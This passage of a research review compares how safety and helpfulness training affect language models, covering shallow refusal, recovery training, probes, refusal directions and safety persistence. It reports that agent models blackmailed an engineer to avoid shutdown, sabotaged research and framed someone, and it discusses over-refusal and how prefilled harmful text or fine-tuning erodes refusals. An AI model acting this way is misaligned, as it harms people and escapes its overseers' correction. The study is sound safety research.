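With the Skywork data, safety accuracy barely fell while chat accuracy dropped by 21 points, as one would expect if safety depended on the opening and helpfulness on the rest. But with UltraFeedback, safety accuracy fell more than chat accuracy.

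The other two datasets, RLHFlow and SHP, are inconclusive. Chat lost more accuracy points than safety in both, but because guessing earns 50%, a fairer measure is the share of accuracy above 50% that remained. For RLHFlow, that share was 72% for chat and 62% for safety. For SHP, it was 85% for chat and 89% for safety. Across all four datasets, safety kept a larger share in two and chat did in the other two.

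Individual figures also call for caution. Cutting the RLHFlow responses in half raised accuracy on reasoning tests from 59.8% to 83.7%, a gain that is hard to explain by where the useful information lies in a response. A quarter of a 300-token response is 75 tokens, far more than the opening of a refusal.

Qi, Qiu and colleagues found a lot of information about helpfulness near the start of responses as well. In a separate test on UltraFeedback's helpfulness labels, a reward model trained on whole responses reached 89% accuracy, and one trained on only the first tenth of each response reached 73%. The SHP results suggest that this also holds for text written by people.

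DPO needed more of the response. Training on whole Skywork responses raised a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 21.5% to 24.9%. Training on only the first half of each response worked just as well (25.2%), but training on only the first quarter gave no improvement (21.1%).

Fine-tuning therefore commonly changes the first words most, and this can't by itself explain why harmlessness and helpfulness respond differently. The difference has to come from how much of each score the opening determines. "I cannot help with that" largely determines the harmlessness score, because the model will go on to complete the refusal. "Here are the steps" sets the format of an answer, but the steps may still be wrong. If the opening also reveals most of what raters care about in a helpful answer, such as whether the model has understood the question, the effect of training on helpfulness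 will look concentrated at the start too. How much the opening reveals depends on the data, so a result from one dataset is weak evidence about preference fine-tuning in general.

### Training a model to change course

To make safety deeper, Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on what they call safety recovery examples. Each combines a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r, and the model learns to write the refusal after the first k tokens of the harmful answer. The loss is

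−log p(r | x, first k tokens of h).

The number of harmful tokens before the refusal, k, was zero half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. In those cases the text switches abruptly from harmful instructions to an apology, which is why such examples don't turn up in ordinary training data. The training used only 256 sets of request, answer and refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions and the model's own earlier answers. The ordinary part had 80% of the weight in the loss.

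Divergence from the pretrained model rose substantially at later positions in harmful answers. Because divergence doesn't show whether a change made the model safer, the researchers also checked what the model wrote. When a response already contained 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model gave a harmful response 57.0% of the time, and the retrained model 4.5%. The retrained model was slightly less helpful, with its win rate on AlpacaEval falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. Scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding changed by little more than a point at most.

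Other researchers have found that the improvement fades further into a response. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a Gemma model trained to refuse mid-response. After 500 tokens of harmful text, it refused between 47% and 61% of the time across four sets of requests, while the original Gemma model almost never did. The extra training did not make the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It refused 12.8% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 14.0% for the original.

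Lyu and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on recovery examples. When the first 50 tokens of a response were harmful, the model gave a harmful response 9% of the time. When 50 harmful tokens came after the start of a refusal, it did so 22% of the time. Training on recovery from various points in a response lowered the second rate to 3% and left the first almost unchanged, at 11%. This suggests that the recovery the model first learned depended partly on where the harmful text appeared.

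Safety can also become deeper without special examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that trains in stages, measuring how much each lowers the probability of the tokens in 200 unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 for standard DPO and 9.0 for the staged version, so even standard DPO clearly reached well past the opening. One reason may be that a DPO pair includes the rejected response, so the loss acts directly on all its tokens, while RLHF acts only on what the model writes. Young concludes that standard training objectives can't produce deep alignment, however well developers optimise them. These figures suggest that this holds less strictly for DPO.

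Bach and colleagues tried to make up for incomplete training at later positions by penalising tokens that are more probable under the pretrained model than under the chat model. They first did this during generation, without further training. Harmful continuations of a badly started response fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores on ability tests changed by about a point or less. Most of the penalised tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, so the method seems to make the model safer by moving it away from its pretrained behaviour in general. Their measure of incomplete training also declined along the response for ordinary instructions, which is further evidence that the pattern isn't specific to harmful requests.

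### Does the model still recognise harm?

A model that continues a harmful answer may no longer represent the answer as harmful, or it may still do so and continue anyway. Two groups tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that sorts the model's internal activations into harmful and harmless, and reached opposite conclusions.

In *From Shallow to Deep*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones, using 100 of each and Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations at the end of the request. The probe was more than 98% accurate at that point, but its accuracy dropped to about 50%, no better than guessing, when the response began with compliant words. They conclude that the model's representation of the user's intent decays as the model writes its response.

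Zhang and colleagues found that the signal became clearer as a harmful response went on, provided they read it at the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, which they inserted into the middle of the response. Probes trained on the activations at that marker were more than 99.5% accurate across several families of models. Probes on the last word the model had written did considerably worse. Inserting the marker also usually made well-aligned models stop and refuse, even hundreds of tokens into a harmful answer.

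The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Both found the signal weak in the words the model had just written. Zhou and colleagues trained their probe at one point and applied it at others, so it may have failed because the information had moved to a different part of the activations. Their remedy starts by training a better probe on the unchanged model to detect harmful intent even after a compliant opening, which could work only if the information were still there.

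Zhang and colleagues' results have a different weakness. By the middle of a harmful response, the context contains harmful text as well as a harmful request, so their probes may detect what the model has written rather than retained information about what the user wanted. The inserted marker also lets the model evaluate the whole conversation again.

The studies also used different requests. Zhou and colleagues compared openly harmful requests with everyday instructions, which are easy to tell apart from the start. Zhang and colleagues included disguised requests, and found harmful and harmless conversations hard to separate before the response began. Taken together, the studies probably mean that a chat model can still detect harm partway through a response, but ordinary training has taught it to act on this mainly at the start of its turn.

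## Whether safety training reaches beyond the cases it was trained on

Safety training can also be narrow. A model may fully refuse every kind of harmful request it saw in training, from the first word of its reply to the last, and still help with a kind it never saw. Applying what was learned in training to new cases is called generalisation. Researchers measure it by testing a model on inputs unlike its training data, and the result depends on whether they change the topic, the wording or the whole setting.

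### Risky words and bad intentions

To respond safely, a model has to identify dangerous things and recognise harmful intent. *Equilibrate RLHF* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. Its "explicit" prompts contain a risky term but no bad intent, such as a user asking about trying the drug phenazepam after seeing good reviews. Its "implicit" prompts express bad intent without a risky term, for example by insulting everyone from a certain region. A third group of prompts has both a risky term and bad intent.

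The next experiment used DPO with a fixed number of implicit examples and up to 100,000 explicit ones. Safety improved quickly at first on both kinds of prompt, then kept improving on explicit prompts but hardly changed on implicit ones.

Tan and colleagues think the model had already learned to handle bad intent, which would explain this apparent failure to generalise. Their other results fit that explanation. After DPO on 14,000 safety examples, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model responded safely to 90.4% of implicit prompts but only 70.5% of explicit ones, so it had much less left to learn about intent.

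Explicit prompts seem to test knowledge. A model that has learned not to recommend illegal drugs still has to know that phenazepam is one, or that acetomorphine is heroin while acetaminophen is an ordinary painkiller. Learning about one drug doesn't help much with another. When Tan and colleagues let a trained model look up information and check its own answer, its score on explicit prompts rose from 72.9% to 90.1%. Safety on these prompts improves with more data, much as factual knowledge does, even though a model can learn to refuse from few examples.

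Choosing examples by kind also reduced the number of safety examples Tan and colleagues needed for the best results from at least 60,000 to about 13,000, of which 10,000 were explicit and 3,000 implicit. Adding 1,000 mixed examples helped a little more. The table shows the Qwen model's results on difficult prompts from a search app and its average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

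| Safety training | Safe responses | Ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 54.5% | 79.5% |
| DPO, 20,000 examples | 69.9% | 79.3% |
| DPO, 60,000 examples | 76.6% | 71.0% |
| DPO, 14,000 chosen examples | 75.3% | 80.3% |
| Modified DPO, 14,000 chosen examples | about 90% | 80.4% |

With ordinary DPO, the 14,000 selected examples did almost as well as 60,000 others, without the loss of ability. The jump to 90% came instead from a version of DPO that trains only on the most important parts of each response, chosen using scores from human annotators. On two public test sets, the larger dataset still gave slightly safer models in three of four comparisons.

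This study also uses an unusual definition of safety, which requires models to avoid certain political events altogether. In one example, a user uses a racial slur for a drug-taker, says they are afraid of him and asks how to protect themselves. The response labelled safe is a flat refusal. Some of the steady improvement on explicit prompts may therefore be what other researchers would call over-refusal.

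### From chat to action

Tan and colleagues' models only had to answer questions. Acting as an agent, using tools such as email to pursue a goal, is a bigger change of setting. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly as agents in fictional scenarios, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute the failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models to the fact that nearly all the data meant to make them helpful and harmless consisted of chats without tools. They think that when the model faced a dilemma as an agent, it relied on what it had learned in pretraining, where many stories about AI systems end badly. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

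They then tried to repair Claude Sonnet 4 with several kinds of SFT data. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions across three tests, in which the model has a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model acts acceptably | 30 million | 15% |
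| Similar dilemmas, in which it also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

Thousands of examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situations had only a modest effect. To get the explanations, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model that wrote the examples extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to work within established rules, then removed those instructions before training. The actions were acceptable in both datasets, so the difference between 15% and 3% must come from the rest of the response.

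The advice data look much less like the tests. In these conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the model, which has no tools and nothing at stake, talks the problem through with them. Yet training on this dataset worked as well as training on dilemmas similar to the tests, and it took about one twenty-eighth as many tokens.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best overall, while training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not improve the audit results. After that training, a low rate of blackmail in the tests therefore no longer indicated that the model behaved well elsewhere.

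The audit comparison alone can't show that the reasons made the difference, because the advice data also moved the dilemma from the model to the user and covered more varied situations. A separate experiment left out the last step in producing the advice data, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The content of the response therefore matters a great deal, though this experiment used the three tests and not the audit.

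Training on a large set of texts about the constitution, together with stories about AI characters who behave well, also lowered the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvements from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

Even superficial variety in the training prompts helped a little. Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary harmful chat requests and added descriptions of tools that were useless for the task, along with longer and more varied system prompts (the developer's instructions to the model). Reinforcement learning on a mixture that included these requests improved behaviour in the agent tests faster than training on plain chats. The added tools make the prompts look more like the tests, so we would expect some carry-over. That similarity can't explain why the advice data worked, because they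 include no tools.

These experiments mostly used SFT, although Kutasov and colleagues say that reinforcement learning on the same prompts had similar effects.

### How often narrow training stays narrow

In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' result for training on similar dilemmas. But Lindsey's assessment is about alignment training in general, so it gives no reason to think that helpfulness generalises any better.

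Training aimed at a narrow problem can also work more widely. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train away ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, these methods were chosen by a search that scored each attempt on several benchmarks, which probably favours methods that generalise, so the result doesn't show that a typical attempt would generalise.

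### Predicting what the user will say

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) looked for effects of safety training on how a model predicts the user's words. Fine-tuning normally computes its loss only on the assistant's words and uses the user's words as context. If a model has only learned how the assistant should reply, it should still predict users' words much as its pretrained version does.

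In Nguyen's test, a user says that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks they will request, one harmless and one harmful. The message stops just before the result, and the model predicts the next word. Let

q = p(heads) / (p(heads) + p(tails)).

If heads stands for the harmless task, the model's probability of the harmless outcome is q. If tails does, it is 1 − q. The bias is the average of

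P(harmless outcome) − P(harmful outcome),

which is zero for a model that treats the coin as fair. A bias of 0.66 means that the model gives the harmless outcome an 83% chance.

A model might also favour the word "heads", or whichever task comes first. To cancel out these preferences, Nguyen paired 10 harmless tasks with 10 harmful ones and wrote four versions of each pair, switching the order of the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each. Most pretrained models had a bias close to zero, but many of the chat models did not.

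| Chat model | Bias | Chance given to the harmless outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.66 | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.58 | 79% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.58 | 79% |

Nguyen concludes that the bias grows with model size within each family, apart from a small Gemma model with a slightly negative bias. But the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model has a larger bias here than the 32-billion-parameter one.

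Preference fine-tuning seems to be the source of the bias in at least one model. OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct showed no bias after SFT, but its bias rose sharply after DPO. A related model, trained mainly to reason, also went through SFT and DPO, but its bias stayed near zero throughout. Its preference pairs compared stronger and weaker reasoning, whereas the Instruct model's pairs compared chat responses. This suggests that the bias comes from preferences about how an assistant should behave rather than from DPO itself, although the two models differed in other ways.

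Further experiments link the bias to the assistant's preferences. Nguyen asked six chat models which task in each pair they would rather do. All six preferred the harmless task every time, and the more strongly they preferred it, the more they tended to favour the harmless side of the coin. Across the models, the correlation was 0.62 when averaged by harmful task and 0.46 for individual pairs.

Nguyen also tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, give reckless financial advice or encourage dangerous sports. Such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely. Although the users in the training data made innocent requests, the training on sports and finance turned Llama's small positive bias negative, at −0.14 and −0.17. The same training weakened the bias in the larger Qwen models but didn't reverse it.

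These results show that safety training affects more than the words a model writes as the assistant. The model probably hasn't merely learned what users are like, because safety data contain many harmful requests, and learning about users from them should make it predict more harmful requests, not fewer. The special markers of the chat format don't cause the bias either, because it also appears in plain text.

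But a biased coin prediction doesn't show that a model will behave safely. Other researchers first found the bias in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also trained on dilemmas like those in the blackmail tests. According to Kutasov and colleagues, the model almost stopped blackmailing anyone but still misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in situations unlike its training. A preference can therefore affect what a model predicts in the user's turn without reliably guiding what it does in unfamiliar situations. Nguyen also leaves open whether the assistant's character influences the model's predictions about other people, or whether training has given the whole model its own preference.

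### Directions and circuits for refusal

Refusal might spread to new topics because many different requests trigger the same process inside the model. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues described refusal as depending on a single direction in a model's activations. A simple way to find such a direction is to subtract one average from another:

r = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts.

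Researchers can then add a multiple of r to the model's activations to push it towards refusing, or subtract it to push it towards complying. This is called steering. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reviews later work that found several independent directions for refusal, and that models can represent harm separately from the decision to refuse.

Nguyen and colleagues (a different Nguyen) studied whether the training method changes this internal process. They trained three versions of each of three pretrained models: one with SFT, one with SFT on examples that explain why a request is safe or harmful before responding, and one on preference pairs with ORPO, which, unlike DPO, doesn't need a starting model for comparison. They tested all the models on 2,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, 420 direct and disguised ones from StrongREJECT, and the harmless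 requests in XSTest that resemble harmful ones.

| Model and training | Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | Harmful responses, StrongREJECT | Look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, SFT with reasons | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, SFT with reasons | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
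| Qwen, SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen, SFT with reasons | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Adding reasons made the Llama and Gemma models much safer on StrongREJECT and reduced over-refusal in all three models. It made little difference on WildJailbreak, where ORPO did far better. So training on reasons doesn't always generalise best, and the conclusion can depend even on which disguised requests are used for testing.

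ORPO's advantage may come partly from training on more safety data, which could have improved its results on harmful requests. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 from a safety dataset. ORPO needs preference pairs, so the researchers built a separate set of 11,179 examples for it from the safety dataset.

The training methods did change the models' internals in different ways. In all three models, the refusal directions from SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from training with reasons. To find which parts most affected refusal, the researchers copied activations between runs on harmful and harmless prompts and measured the change in refusal. In the Llama model trained by plain SFT, one attention head, a part that moves information between tokens, had a large effect against refusal. That effect was weaker after training with reasons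 and weakest after ORPO.

Refusal and general ability also shared more internal processes in some models than in others. Steering the SFT-trained Llama model towards refusal cut its accuracy on a knowledge test from 35.5% to 16.5%, while the corresponding Gemma model's accuracy stayed between 53% and 55%. We cannot directly infer from these results how widely safety will generalise, because training with reasons produced the most distinctive internal process but not the best protection against disguised requests.

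Part of the mechanism for refusal exists before any fine-tuning. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) searched three pretrained models for a small circuit, a group of neurons that could produce refusals without the other neurons in its layers. The circuits it found contained less than 1% of the candidate neurons. Each circuit produced refusals to every harmful request in a dataset not used in the search, while the complete pretrained models refused between 16% and 48%. Removing the circuits reduced refusals to zero.

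However, the search never rewarded a circuit for answering harmless requests, so the result is stronger evidence that pretrained models can produce refusals than that they can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

There is also no single fixed circuit. When Yu and colleagues repeated the search on the same model, the circuits they found overlapped by only 26% on average. Changing a small part of a model can still affect its behaviour widely, though. When the team restricted safety training to the neurons in one circuit, the models gave fewer harmful responses to two sets of harmful requests than after ordinary SFT or DPO, and kept more of their general ability.

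### The missing comparison with helpfulness

None of these researchers tested whether helpfulness generalises more widely than harmlessness. Tan and colleagues measured general ability, as did Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, but only to see whether safety training had damaged it. Kutasov and colleagues did not compare the two goals, and the coin test only compares harmless tasks with harmful ones.

A fair comparison would train one copy of a model on a few kinds of harmful request and another on a few kinds of useful task, then test each on kinds left out of its training. The share of the gain that carried over would be

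(gain from training on other kinds) / (gain from training on the tested kind).

Existing results allow a rough estimate of how much of the gain from direct training a model gets from training on other cases. In Kutasov and colleagues' tests, training on advice to users reduced harmful actions as much as the best direct training did, so the share was about 100%. For helpfulness, Raghavendra and colleagues' mathematics scores were 14.7% after training on general chat examples and 46.5% after training on mathematics examples. Whatever the pretrained model's score was, general chat training produced at most 14.7 / 46.5, or about 32%, of the gain from mathematics training.

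We would expect the opposite if safety training always generalized less than helpfulness training. But the advice data were the best of the many datasets Anthropic tried, and nobody designed the chat examples to teach mathematics. Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt, which used 30 million tokens of acceptable actions in very similar dilemmas, achieved only a third of the reduction that the advice data did.

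## What survives when one kind of training follows the other

Developers train models in stages, so what a model learns in one stage has to survive the next. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends using DPO to teach safety before rewarding a model for completing tasks, because the task reward may otherwise lead the model to drop a safeguard for a few extra points. This order makes sense only if safety lasts through later training, and in most chat studies it partly wears off. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, expected the same of agents but found that most of the safety gain remained.

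### Two rounds of training for agents

Plaut used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model acts as an agent and another simulates the tools it calls. Most of the requests are legitimate but leave out something important. One user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin without saying by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a figure and changed the patient's record. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose instead.

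An evaluator model grades each attempt from 0 to 3, once for safety and once for helpfulness. The guess scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, while the question scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. Plaut had removed every mention of safety from the evaluator's instructions for grading helpfulness, so a risky attempt that succeeded could still score 3 for helpfulness.

Plaut ran 27 models on every task and had two evaluators, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, grade the 3,888 attempts. Two attempts at the same task became a preference pair if their grades differed by at least two points. Plaut then used DPO to train four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on safety then helpfulness, on helpfulness then safety, and on the average of the two grades. In a second round, DPO penalized distance from the model that the first round had produced.

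Each model was trained on half the tasks and tested on the other half. Different evaluators graded its training and its tests, so it could not score well just by learning one evaluator's quirks. The table shows grades averaged over the four models and both evaluators, with β, the strength of the DPO penalty, set to 0.05.

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 1.35 | 2.22 |
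| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

Safety training raised the safety grade by about one point, and a later round of helpfulness training took back only 0.15. Plaut turns this comparison into a measure of persistence:

persistence of safety = (safety after both rounds − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only),

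where "both rounds" means safety first and helpfulness second. Suppose safety training alone gives a safety score of 2.4, helpfulness training alone gives 1.4, and one followed by the other gives 2.24. Persistence is then (2.24 − 1.4) / (2.4 − 1.4) = 0.84, or 84%. It would be 0% if the second round left the model no safer than helpfulness training alone, and 100% if the second round had no effect on safety. To measure the persistence of helpfulness, the two goals swap places in the formula.

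| Model | Safety, β = 0.05 | Safety, β = 0.1 | Helpfulness, β = 0.05 | Helpfulness, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 89% | −10% | −21% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 79% | 64% | 24% | 27% |
| Phi 4 (14B) | 76% | 78% | 40% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88% | 105% | −12% | 1% |
| Average | 84% | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| 95% interval for the average | 79% to 90% | 76% to 94% | −1% to 20% | −12% to 16% |

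Safety persisted far better than helpfulness in every model. A negative figure means the model ended up less helpful than after safety training alone, though most of the negative figures are small enough to be due to chance.

These runs used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all of a model's weights. With larger matrices, average safety persistence was 80% at the lower β and 92% at the higher one. Average helpfulness persistence was 17% at the lower β, and the estimate at the higher β was too uncertain to be useful.

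Averaging across evaluators obscures a difference in safety persistence, which was about 100% when Qwen 3 32B graded the tests and about 70% when GPT-5 mini did. The two evaluators also graded models trained on different preference pairs, so the difference could come from either the grading or the training. Both figures are well above those for helpfulness.

### Did the helpfulness training work?

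A helpfulness persistence of 4% to 11% means that earlier helpfulness training did not protect the models from losing helpfulness during safety training. It does not mean that safety training erased a gain, because helpfulness training had left the average helpfulness grade unchanged at about 2.2. The large gap in the formula's denominator comes from safety training, which lowered the grade to 1.48.

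Plaut chose the opposite kind of training as the baseline because the original models' scores reflect decisions their developers made. If we use the original models as the baseline instead, safety persistence is about 86%, almost the same as before. Helpfulness persistence has no meaningful value because the helpfulness gain over that baseline is zero.

One reason helpfulness didn't improve may be that it had only about half as much room to rise as safety. The four models started between 2.2 and 2.7 out of 3 on helpfulness, but only between 1.4 and 1.7 on safety, as graded by Qwen 3 32B. GPT-5 mini gave them lower grades on both, with a similar gap.

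This can't explain what happened after safety training, though. The models' helpfulness score had fallen from 2.22 to 1.48, and a full round of helpfulness training recovered only 0.14 of the 0.73 points lost. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was ineffective in general but cannot rule it out, and the weak recovery is a good reason to take that possibility seriously. Ineffective training would leave almost anything the models learned in the first round intact.

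Another possible explanation is that the DPO penalty kept the second round close to the safety-trained model. Plaut replies that the first round had the same penalty and changed the models much more, and that the penalty applied in both orders, so it cannot explain why the two orders gave different results. The table supports this reply, since under the same penalty, second-round safety training moved the safety grade by 0.65, while second-round helpfulness training moved it by 0.15.

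The final grades also depend very little on the order. Safety followed by helpfulness gave 2.24 and 1.62, and helpfulness followed by safety gave 2.13 and 1.58. The later training did not simply override the earlier training, which would have made the first model clearly more helpful and less safe than the second. Training on both at once gave nearly the same grades, although that run used only 2,000 to 3,600 pairs, compared with 10,000 to 13,000 for each separate goal.

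Plaut's rule for selecting pairs, which required scores to differ by at least two points, may have contributed to the difference in strength. Asking the user before acting typically earns 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, while completing the task in a risky way earns 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. The safety scores differ enough to form pairs that teach the model to ask first. The helpfulness scores differ by only one point, so helpfulness training would rarely teach a model to stop asking and act. Evaluators don't always give the typical scores, so some of these helpfulness pairs may still have qualified, and Plaut did not test a smaller minimum gap.

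Plaut suggests that safety and helpfulness overlap in these tasks, so a safety-trained model may already be close to a local optimum for helpfulness. For example, using the tools to find out what is safe before acting typically scores 3 on both.

A total refusal also usually scores 3 for safety but 0 for helpfulness. Safety training could have succeeded partly by teaching the models to do less, which would fit the drop in helpfulness. Helpfulness pairs penalise this strategy, because a refusal graded 0 can lose to an attempt graded 2 or 3. If the models had mostly learned to refuse, an effective second round should have recovered much more helpfulness. We can't tell from the averages whether the models seldom refused outright or the second round was too weak to change their behaviour.

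### Refusals that wear off in chat models

Plaut reviews earlier chat studies in which safety was much less durable. Even fine-tuning on harmless data eroded refusals, though less than fine-tuning designed to remove them. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026; not the Lu of the kernel experiments) measured how much refusal a model loses during ordinary preference training. They used SFT to teach a one-billion-parameter OLMo model to refuse, then ran DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, which compares answers to general instructions.

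They also tried to make refusal last longer by changing the end of pretraining. One copy of the model finished with 500 million tokens of ordinary web text, and another with the same amount of safety text, which described harmful scenarios and criticised unsafe draft responses. The table shows how many percentage points each copy's refusal rate fell during DPO.

| Harmful requests | Web text last | Safety text last |
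|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, harmful prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The losses are large even though the DPO data were not meant to change refusal. They also vary widely between tests, so the same training could look almost harmless or very damaging depending on which set of harmful requests is used. Lu and colleagues identified refusals by their phrasing, but a separate classifier agreed with 97% to 99% of their labels.

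After SFT, the two copies refused about equally often and scored within about a point of each other on general tests, so those results didn't show which copy would keep more of its refusals. Ending pretraining with other text, such as mathematics or writing about how AI should behave, gave little or no consistent protection.

The timing of the safety text mattered too. When Lu and colleagues trained the model on safety text and then on another 500 million tokens of web text, it lost an average of 36 points of refusal during DPO. When they used the same text but put the safety text last, it lost 21.

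This protection almost disappeared when the 500 million tokens made up about 0.01% of pretraining, rather than about 1% as in the main experiment. The protected copy also refused more harmless requests, and the two copies' responses differed at most weakly in harmfulness, as measured by a classifier. Lu and colleagues conclude that the safety text preserved a general tendency to refuse, not a better ability to recognise harm.

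Training without preference data can also erode safety. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach both copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, with a reward that depended only on the arithmetic. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the copy that had finished on web text and by 6.1 points in the copy that had finished on safety text. These losses weaken the case for simply putting safety training before task training.

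*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes a related remedy for Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models, which adds a stage of safety training between pretraining and SFT. As the share of safety examples in the later SFT data shrank, models without this stage became less safe, while the safety of models with it stayed stable. Later training can also erode safety very little without such a remedy, as in Tülu 3, where DPO barely changed it.

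### Preference pairs that reward compliance

In these experiments, refusal declined as a side effect. Preference data can also directly teach a model to comply with harmful requests. In Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, Bhalla and colleagues found pairs in which the preferred response complied with an unsafe request and the rejected one did not. They found these pairs by breaking a model's internal activations down into interpretable features and looking for features that were more common in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones.

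The same comparison predicted how DPO would change the model's responses. Across groups of features, differences in the data accounted for about 90% of the variation in those changes. In one example, the SFT model declined an unsafe request and redirected the user, but after further training with DPO, it largely complied and added disclaimers.

Bhalla and colleagues repeated the training on four Llama and OLMo models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. All four refused fewer harmful requests after DPO than after SFT. They also refused fewer harmless requests, including those written to look harmful. DPO made the models more likely to comply in general, which was an improvement for the harmless requests.

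Changing the reward could prevent the loss. Bhalla and colleagues added a term to the DPO objective that offset the pairs' signal against refusing, and varied its weight. Of the methods they tried, only this one fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests across the four models without increasing refusals of harmless ones. It also kept much of the general ability that DPO had added. So a preference stage that usually weakens safeguards can strengthen them if developers know what the pairs reward.

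### Mixing the two kinds of data

Training on both goals at once avoids the question of order, but one goal may still dominate. Zhang, Torr and colleagues compared several ways of training Mistral 7B in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (2024). They used 30,000 helpfulness pairs from UltraFeedback and 30,000 safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table gives each model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the share of its responses that were harmless when prompts were meant to elicit harmful text.

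| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness only | 11.0% | 62.9% |
| DPO, safety only | 4.3% | 96.9% |
| DPO, both mixed | 14.7% | 39.7% |
| IPO, both mixed | 13.2% | 89.8% |
| BFPO, both mixed | 13.3% | 95.2% |

Although the mixture contained equal numbers of helpfulness and safety pairs, training on it with ordinary DPO produced a model that was the most helpful but also by far the least safe. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a simple mixture biases training towards helpfulness, and that the right proportions are hard to find.

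Oddly, adding 30,000 safety pairs made the model less safe than training on helpfulness alone. Part of the reason may be that the helpfulness-only model is Zephyr-7b-beta, which other developers had already released, so the two models may differ in more than their preference data. The comparison between the mixed and safety-only models is more reliable, and the mixed model's harmless share was 57 points lower.

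The data alone did not cause this drop, because IPO did reasonably well on both safety and helpfulness with the same mixture. IPO is a variant of DPO that trains towards a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected responses instead of an ever wider one. The IPO model gave a harmless response 89.8% of the time and scored only 1.5 points lower than the DPO model on AlpacaEval.

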